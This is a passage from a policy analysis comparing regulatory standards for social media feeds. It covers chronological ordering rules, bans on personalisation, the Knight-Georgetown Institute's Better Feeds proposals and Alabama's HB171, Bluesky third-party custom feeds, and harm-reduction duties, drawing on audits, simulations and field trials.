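Every major party in the study gained reach from ranking, but the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%. In Britain, the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Based on the Canadian figures, moving a user from the ranked feed to the chronological one would have cut the Liberals' reach by 30% and the Conservatives' by 63%.

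Each party may have gained partly because people on ranked feeds viewed more posts, but that can't easily explain why some parties gained more than others. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. A party's combined reach counts each user once, so it depends on how much its members' audiences overlap.

Huszár and colleagues found no sign that ranking favoured politicians at the extremes. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from it than moderate ones. Among American news sources, however, one of the two rating systems the researchers used showed partisan outlets being amplified more than centrist ones. These results describe Twitter before Musk bought it, so they can't establish how X's ranking affects any party today.

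In the simulations, time order had conflicting effects on political division. Larooij and Törnberg found that users still overwhelmingly followed their own side, and that the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger. They suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is neutral.

Pisani and colleagues found less division with a chronological feed in their model. They measured modularity, which rises as the audiences of different politicians and outlets separate into distinct groups. Modularity fell by 0.11 when every user had the chronological feed, and it still fell in 86% of runs when only a tenth of users had it. But users in the model couldn't discover anyone new, whereas Twitter's ranked feed had exposed people to the other side by helping them discover new people.

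The audits compare feeds built on people's existing follow lists, and those lists may matter more than the sorting. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), Duskin and colleagues had test accounts build follow lists with and without Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow. According to Efstratiou and colleagues, the accounts that ignored the suggestions built more homogeneous networks. A law that removed these suggestions along with recommended posts could therefore leave new users with a narrower range of views, although X's current suggestions may work differently.

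### Variety of topics

Researchers have studied the effect on topics least. Bandy and Diakopoulos found that Twitter's ranking slightly amplified a cluster of political posts and reduced the visibility of posts about COVID-19 deaths and health information. Those health posts were more visible in time order, but that result depended on what Twitter's users were posting during the pandemic. The trials on Facebook and X showed that time order can raise the share of political posts on one platform and lower it on another.

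In a chronological feed, variety depends on whom the user follows and how often those accounts post. Suppose someone follows 60 football accounts that each post five times a day and 40 local news accounts that each post once. Football makes up 60% of the follow list but 88% of the feed. A ranked feed might show more local news because this person always opens it, or drop it altogether because they also click on football. In a chronological feed, the user has to correct the balance by unfollowing some football accounts.

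## Other standards a regulator could apply

A rule requiring chronological order removes a ranked feed's engagement weights, but it also removes the feed's quality scores and its recommendations of unfamiliar creators. A regulator who wants to keep some of those benefits could instead restrict the data a platform uses, require it to rank for a different goal, let outsiders do the ranking, or make the company responsible for reducing harm.

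### Popularity without personalisation

A regulator can check compliance with a ban on personalisation mainly by comparing the feeds of accounts with different histories. Such a ban still lets a platform rank posts by overall popularity, as TikTok does in its popularity chart.

Popularity ranking may concentrate attention far more than time order does. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated 1,000 users for 60 days, with each feed holding ten posts from the previous 72 hours.

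| How the feed chose posts | Recent posts shown to anyone | Creators shown to anyone | Inequality among creators (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first, from everyone | 38.4% | 100% | 0.27 |
| Most reactions first, from everyone | 1.8% | 50.9% | 0.73 |
| Posts liked by users with similar tastes | 99.7% | 100% | 0.24 |
| 60% from followed accounts, newest first | 93.2% | 100% | 0.33 |
| 60% from followed accounts, most reactions first | 74.5% | 100% | 0.72 |

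The simulated users reacted at random, so the most popular posts were no better than the others. A post that happened to get reactions early rose in the feed, where it got more reactions. The reactions a post had received by ten hours predicted its later exposure almost perfectly.

The third feed in the table is personalised, so a ban on personalisation would prohibit the method that spread attention most evenly and permit the one that concentrated it most. Deployed systems of that type often favour popular items, because real users' likes cluster, and Morini and colleagues warn against assuming that they would spread attention as evenly. But *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) tested personalised recommendations on a news site and found that they, too, spread readers' exposure across articles more evenly than the site's usual selection.

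Where the law requires only an option, a regulator has to check that the option works in practice. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared audits under the Digital Services Act and found that the reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. The auditors confirmed in both reports that users could select and change their preferred feed "at any time" and that the control was easy to reach. The Amsterdam court took a different view of Meta's controls.

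### Ranking for what users say they want

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects research with technology policy, wants platforms to keep ranking posts but change what they rank for. *Better Feeds*, written by researchers and technologists the institute convened, proposes ranking for "long-term user value", meaning what people want when they stop and think about it rather than what they click on.

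A platform could do this with much the same software it uses now. It would predict whether a user would call a post worth their time if asked, instead of whether they would comment on it. In the earlier example of three posts, B came first because the user was likely to comment on it. If the platform predicted a 20% chance that the user would call B worth their time and a 60% chance for C, C would move above B.

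*Better Feeds* would require platforms to publish the data and weights they use in ranking, and the measures they use to judge their product teams. Users could choose among ranking systems, including at least one designed for long-term value, which would be the default for minors. The paper also recommends that jurisdictions outside the United States make it the default for adults.

Platforms would also have to run long-term comparisons, called holdouts, in which some users go without design changes for at least 12 months. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a later commentary from the institute, gives the example of a platform that sends fewer annoying notifications. Daily use might dip at first, and a team judged on quarterly figures would drop the change, even if users would have been more satisfied and more likely to stay after a year. Facebook made the opposite error when it removed quality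 scores, which produced an early gain that later turned into a loss.

### The model text and Alabama's HB 171

The institute turned these proposals into draft clauses for legislators in *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*. The clauses require at least one ranking system optimised on "high-value data". High-value data means what users tell the platform in surveys, settings and ratings, or the platform's predictions of what they would say, but not clicks, likes or comments.

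However, the draft doesn't restrict the data behind those predictions, so a platform could use someone's clicks to predict their survey answers. That is reasonable, since most people rarely answer surveys. The bigger weakness is that the platform writes the questions. If it asks "Would you watch another video like this?", the predicted answers may follow viewing time so closely that the feed hardly changes.

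The draft's disclosure rule is weaker than the report's because platforms would sort their weights into four groups by importance without giving the numbers. X's disclosure would not have changed when it cut the weight of a reply, as long as replies stayed in the top group. The rule also needs to define "importance", which could mean an action's weight or how much it adds to a post's score. In the three-post example, a comment had five times the weight of a like, but because a like was much more likely, it added 0.10 to post A's score and the comment added only 0.05.

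The draft requires a non-personalised feed by default if a platform doesn't know enough about what minors value. It defines such a feed as one that doesn't depend on the user's personal data, but excludes "publicly available information" from personal data. Likes on Bluesky are public, so a network of that kind could argue that a feed built from a teenager's likes is non-personalised. The institute suggests that states with their own definition of personal data use their definition instead, which might close the gap.

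The holdout clause requires an annual audit and published results, but it doesn't require a platform to change its feed if the results are bad. It also compares this year's feed with last year's. If both rank for engagement, the two groups may be equally dissatisfied, and the results won't show whether a different kind of feed would suit them better. A legislator could require another comparison group with a chronological feed, which several platforms already maintain for their own use.

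Alabama State Representative Ben Robbins introduced *HB171* in January 2026, using parts of this model. The bill combined a New York-style restriction on "addictive feeds" for minors with the four-group disclosure of weights and a control for stating which types of post to recommend or block. As in New York, the wording would have allowed a popularity chart.

The institute called the bill's transparency clause the strongest it knew of in any state, but noted in *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026) that the bill lacked holdouts and defaults designed for long-term value. Enforcement was also weaker than the penalty of up to $5,000 per violation suggests, because a platform couldn't be sued for a violation it fixed within 30 days of a notice, and the text didn't limit how often a company could use that grace period. The bill died in a House committee, according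 to LegiScan's *AL HB171* (2026).

### Is time order or engagement a false choice?

The institute argues that lawmakers wrongly treat engagement-ranked feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones as the only options. Besides the objections about spam and untrustworthy posts, it argues that careful personalisation helps people find good material. In an EU policy brief, also titled *Better Feeds* (2025), it suggests that even the non-profiled option under Article 38 should rank posts by what users as a whole value, not by time.

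Engineers can build other feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives over six months, during and after the 2024 US election campaign, with 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. One alternative ranked posts higher if they were likely to "bridge" divides, for example by showing curiosity or compassion, and another added news from credible outlets.

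Together, the five alternatives reduced participants' dislike of the other party by about 0.03 standard deviations. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X. They reported more negative experiences. Their wellbeing and news knowledge didn't measurably change.

A regulator would struggle to say whether those feeds were better. Society may gain from slightly less hostility between parties, but a standard based on users' own judgment might give more weight to their bad experiences. A time-order rule avoids this question only because it doesn't require any particular result.

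Effects this small also take a lot of data to detect. A simple comparison between a holdout group and a very large user base would need about 10,800 survey answers from the holdout group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.027 standard deviations, the more precise figure from the trial. If 5% of people answer, the group must have more than 200,000 members. Facebook could easily form a group that large, but a network with 200,000 users in total could not. Researchers need fewer answers if they survey the same people before and after, as Stray and colleagues did, but they then have to keep those people in the study.

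The institute acknowledges much of this in its later commentary, which reports that platforms seldom use surveys to rank posts directly, partly because answers are inconsistent and frequent questions annoy people. Most platforms don't run holdouts longer than three months. Defining and measuring long-term value "remains a challenge" even for companies with all the data, so a regulator would depend on those companies for the method as well as the figures.

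The false-choice argument is therefore stronger as advice to designers than as an objection to an ordering rule. A platform that offers a chronological option can still build a better ranked feed, and regulators can compare the two. Time order may also bring some of the same benefits as a better ranked feed. In an experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 election, summarised by Northwestern University (2026), a chronological feed and one designed to diversify posts both showed people less contentious material than engagement ranking did.

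### Letting outsiders rank the feed

A regulator could instead require platforms to let users choose an outside service to rank the posts they see. Researchers call such services "middleware". Bluesky has offered them since 2023 as custom feeds, which anyone can build and any user can add to the app. The feed creator's software selects and orders the posts, and the app displays them.

In *Australians could soon be able to choose what appears*, Daniel Angus and Ashwin Nagappa of Queensland University of Technology call an option to turn off personalised recommendations a sensible start, but argue that Australia shouldn't stop at chronological order. A time-ordered feed can still contain rage bait and misogyny if followed accounts share them. Angus and Nagappa would let a news organisation offer a feed of verified reporting, or a university offer one of new research, alongside a plain chronological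 feed.

Bluesky shows that choice on this scale is possible, though use is very uneven. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 creators and two developers of feed-building tools. They counted users who had liked a feed as subscribers, because Bluesky doesn't reveal who has pinned or viewed one. About 39,000 feeds had no subscribers. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

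Most of the creators interviewed used simple keyword filters and worked unpaid. They also relied heavily on a few tools. One of these, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024, and its developer appealed for help in March 2026 because the service was struggling.

A good feed can still be cheap to run. *Serving the For You Feed*, by the developer known as Spacecowboy, describes a custom feed that finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they liked. About 72,000 people load it each day, on a network where roughly a million people like something each day. It runs on a gaming PC in a living room and costs about $30 a month, excluding the PC.

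This feed had become the most liked on Bluesky by September 2026. That supports the platforms' claim that many people want personalised recommendations, even when a chronological feed is available in the same app. But these users didn't need Bluesky's own ranking to get recommendations, and they can stop using the feed and stay on the network.

Another feed, MySky, lets users change the ranking. Jonathan Stray, who led the ranking challenge, explains in AT Protocol's *MySky* that by default the feed gives equal weight to predicted engagement and to how constructive a post is. Users can adjust both weights and see why each post appeared. The feed has more than 60,000 daily users. Running the full system independently costs thousands of dollars a month because it has to process every post on the network, so Stray recommends that most developers use the project's shared service.

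Under a law requiring this kind of choice, the regulator would check access instead of ranking. It could run a small feed and test whether posts arrive as quickly as they do in the company's feed, whether its feed gets the same data on clicks and views, and whether users can make it their default. A company could formally open its network and still keep most people on its own feed by withholding data or hiding the menu for choosing feeds. One tool developer complained that Bluesky's Discover feed had data on clicks and views that outsiders lacked, although Bluesky has since begun sharing such data. A creator said new Bluesky users were seeing the same top feeds as two years earlier.

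Third-party ranking would be harder to introduce on Facebook or Instagram, where many posts are visible only to friends. Outside services would need permission to read those posts, and each additional service with access could leak them. Outside services can also have commercial incentives. One large news feed on Bluesky earned its creator an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 from ads in a year, with ads making up about 2% of posts. The law's labelling duty would have to cover ads like these, which the network doesn't sell.

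### Duties to assess and reduce harm

The broadest standard leaves the design to the company but requires it to find and reduce the risks its platform creates. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act and Australia's new duty of care work this way. Such a duty can cover both ranking and features like endless scrolling, and it suits TikTok and Facebook alike.

Companies can often dispute in good faith whether they could reasonably have done more to reduce a risk. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson argues that feed algorithms pose risks for some users but concedes that "we don't yet know exactly how to make social media safer".

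A company can also satisfy such a duty with a long risk assessment and a few minor changes, or by choosing a measure on which it already does well. On Twitter, for example, abusive posts made up a smaller share of the posts people viewed in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but the total per person was probably higher. The regulator therefore has to choose the measure in advance.

Specific commitments are easier to enforce. In August 2026, Meta settled child-safety claims by 47 state attorneys general for up to about $17 billion and agreed to change its products. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) lists safer default settings, time limits and age checks among the terms. An inspector can check whether a time limit works without proving that it improves anyone's sleep. Some critics doubt that courts would have upheld the same terms if a law had imposed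 them, so American legislators may not be able to copy the settlement.

### The standards compared

These ratings apply if the ordering rule has all five clauses and sets a default that users can change, and if platforms comply with the ban on personalisation by ranking posts by popularity.

| Standard | Ease of checking | Ease of evasion | User choice | Content diversity | Fit with recommendation-based services |
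|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering rule | **High.** Most breaches are visible on screen, though missing posts are harder to explain. | **Low to medium.** Spam filters and gaps in the definition of a feed leave some room. | **Medium.** Users choose the accounts and can switch feeds, but can't adjust the order. | **Mixed.** Attention spreads more evenly, but news may come more from the user's own side. | **Poor.** People who follow nobody get an empty feed. |
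| Ban on personalisation | **Medium.** Paired accounts can reveal profiling but can't rule it out. | **High.** A popularity chart complies and still rewards provocation. | **Low.** Everyone gets much the same posts. | **Low.** A few popular posts can take nearly all the views. | **Good.** The feed works without a follow list. |
| *Better Feeds* | **Low.** Disclosures are easy to inspect, but long-term value takes surveys and at least a year to measure. | **Medium to high.** The platform writes the questions and picks the measures. | **High.** Users can choose a ranking system and state preferences. | **Uncertain.** It depends on what users ask for. | **Good.** Platforms can keep recommending posts from strangers. |
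| Third-party ranking | **Medium.** A regulator can test access by running its own feed. | **Medium to high.** A platform can withhold data or hide the menu. | **Very high.** Users can pick almost any method, including time order. | **Potentially high.** Many kinds of feed can exist, but most attract few users. | **Medium.** Outsiders can recommend posts but need viewing data to do it well. |
| Harm-reduction duty | **Low.** The regulator must prove both a risk and a reasonable remedy. | **High.** Paperwork and well-chosen measures can stand in for real changes. | **Low.** The company and the regulator make the main decisions. | **Uncertain.** Safer ranking may help, but cautious companies may remove lawful posts. | **Good.** The duty applies to any design. |
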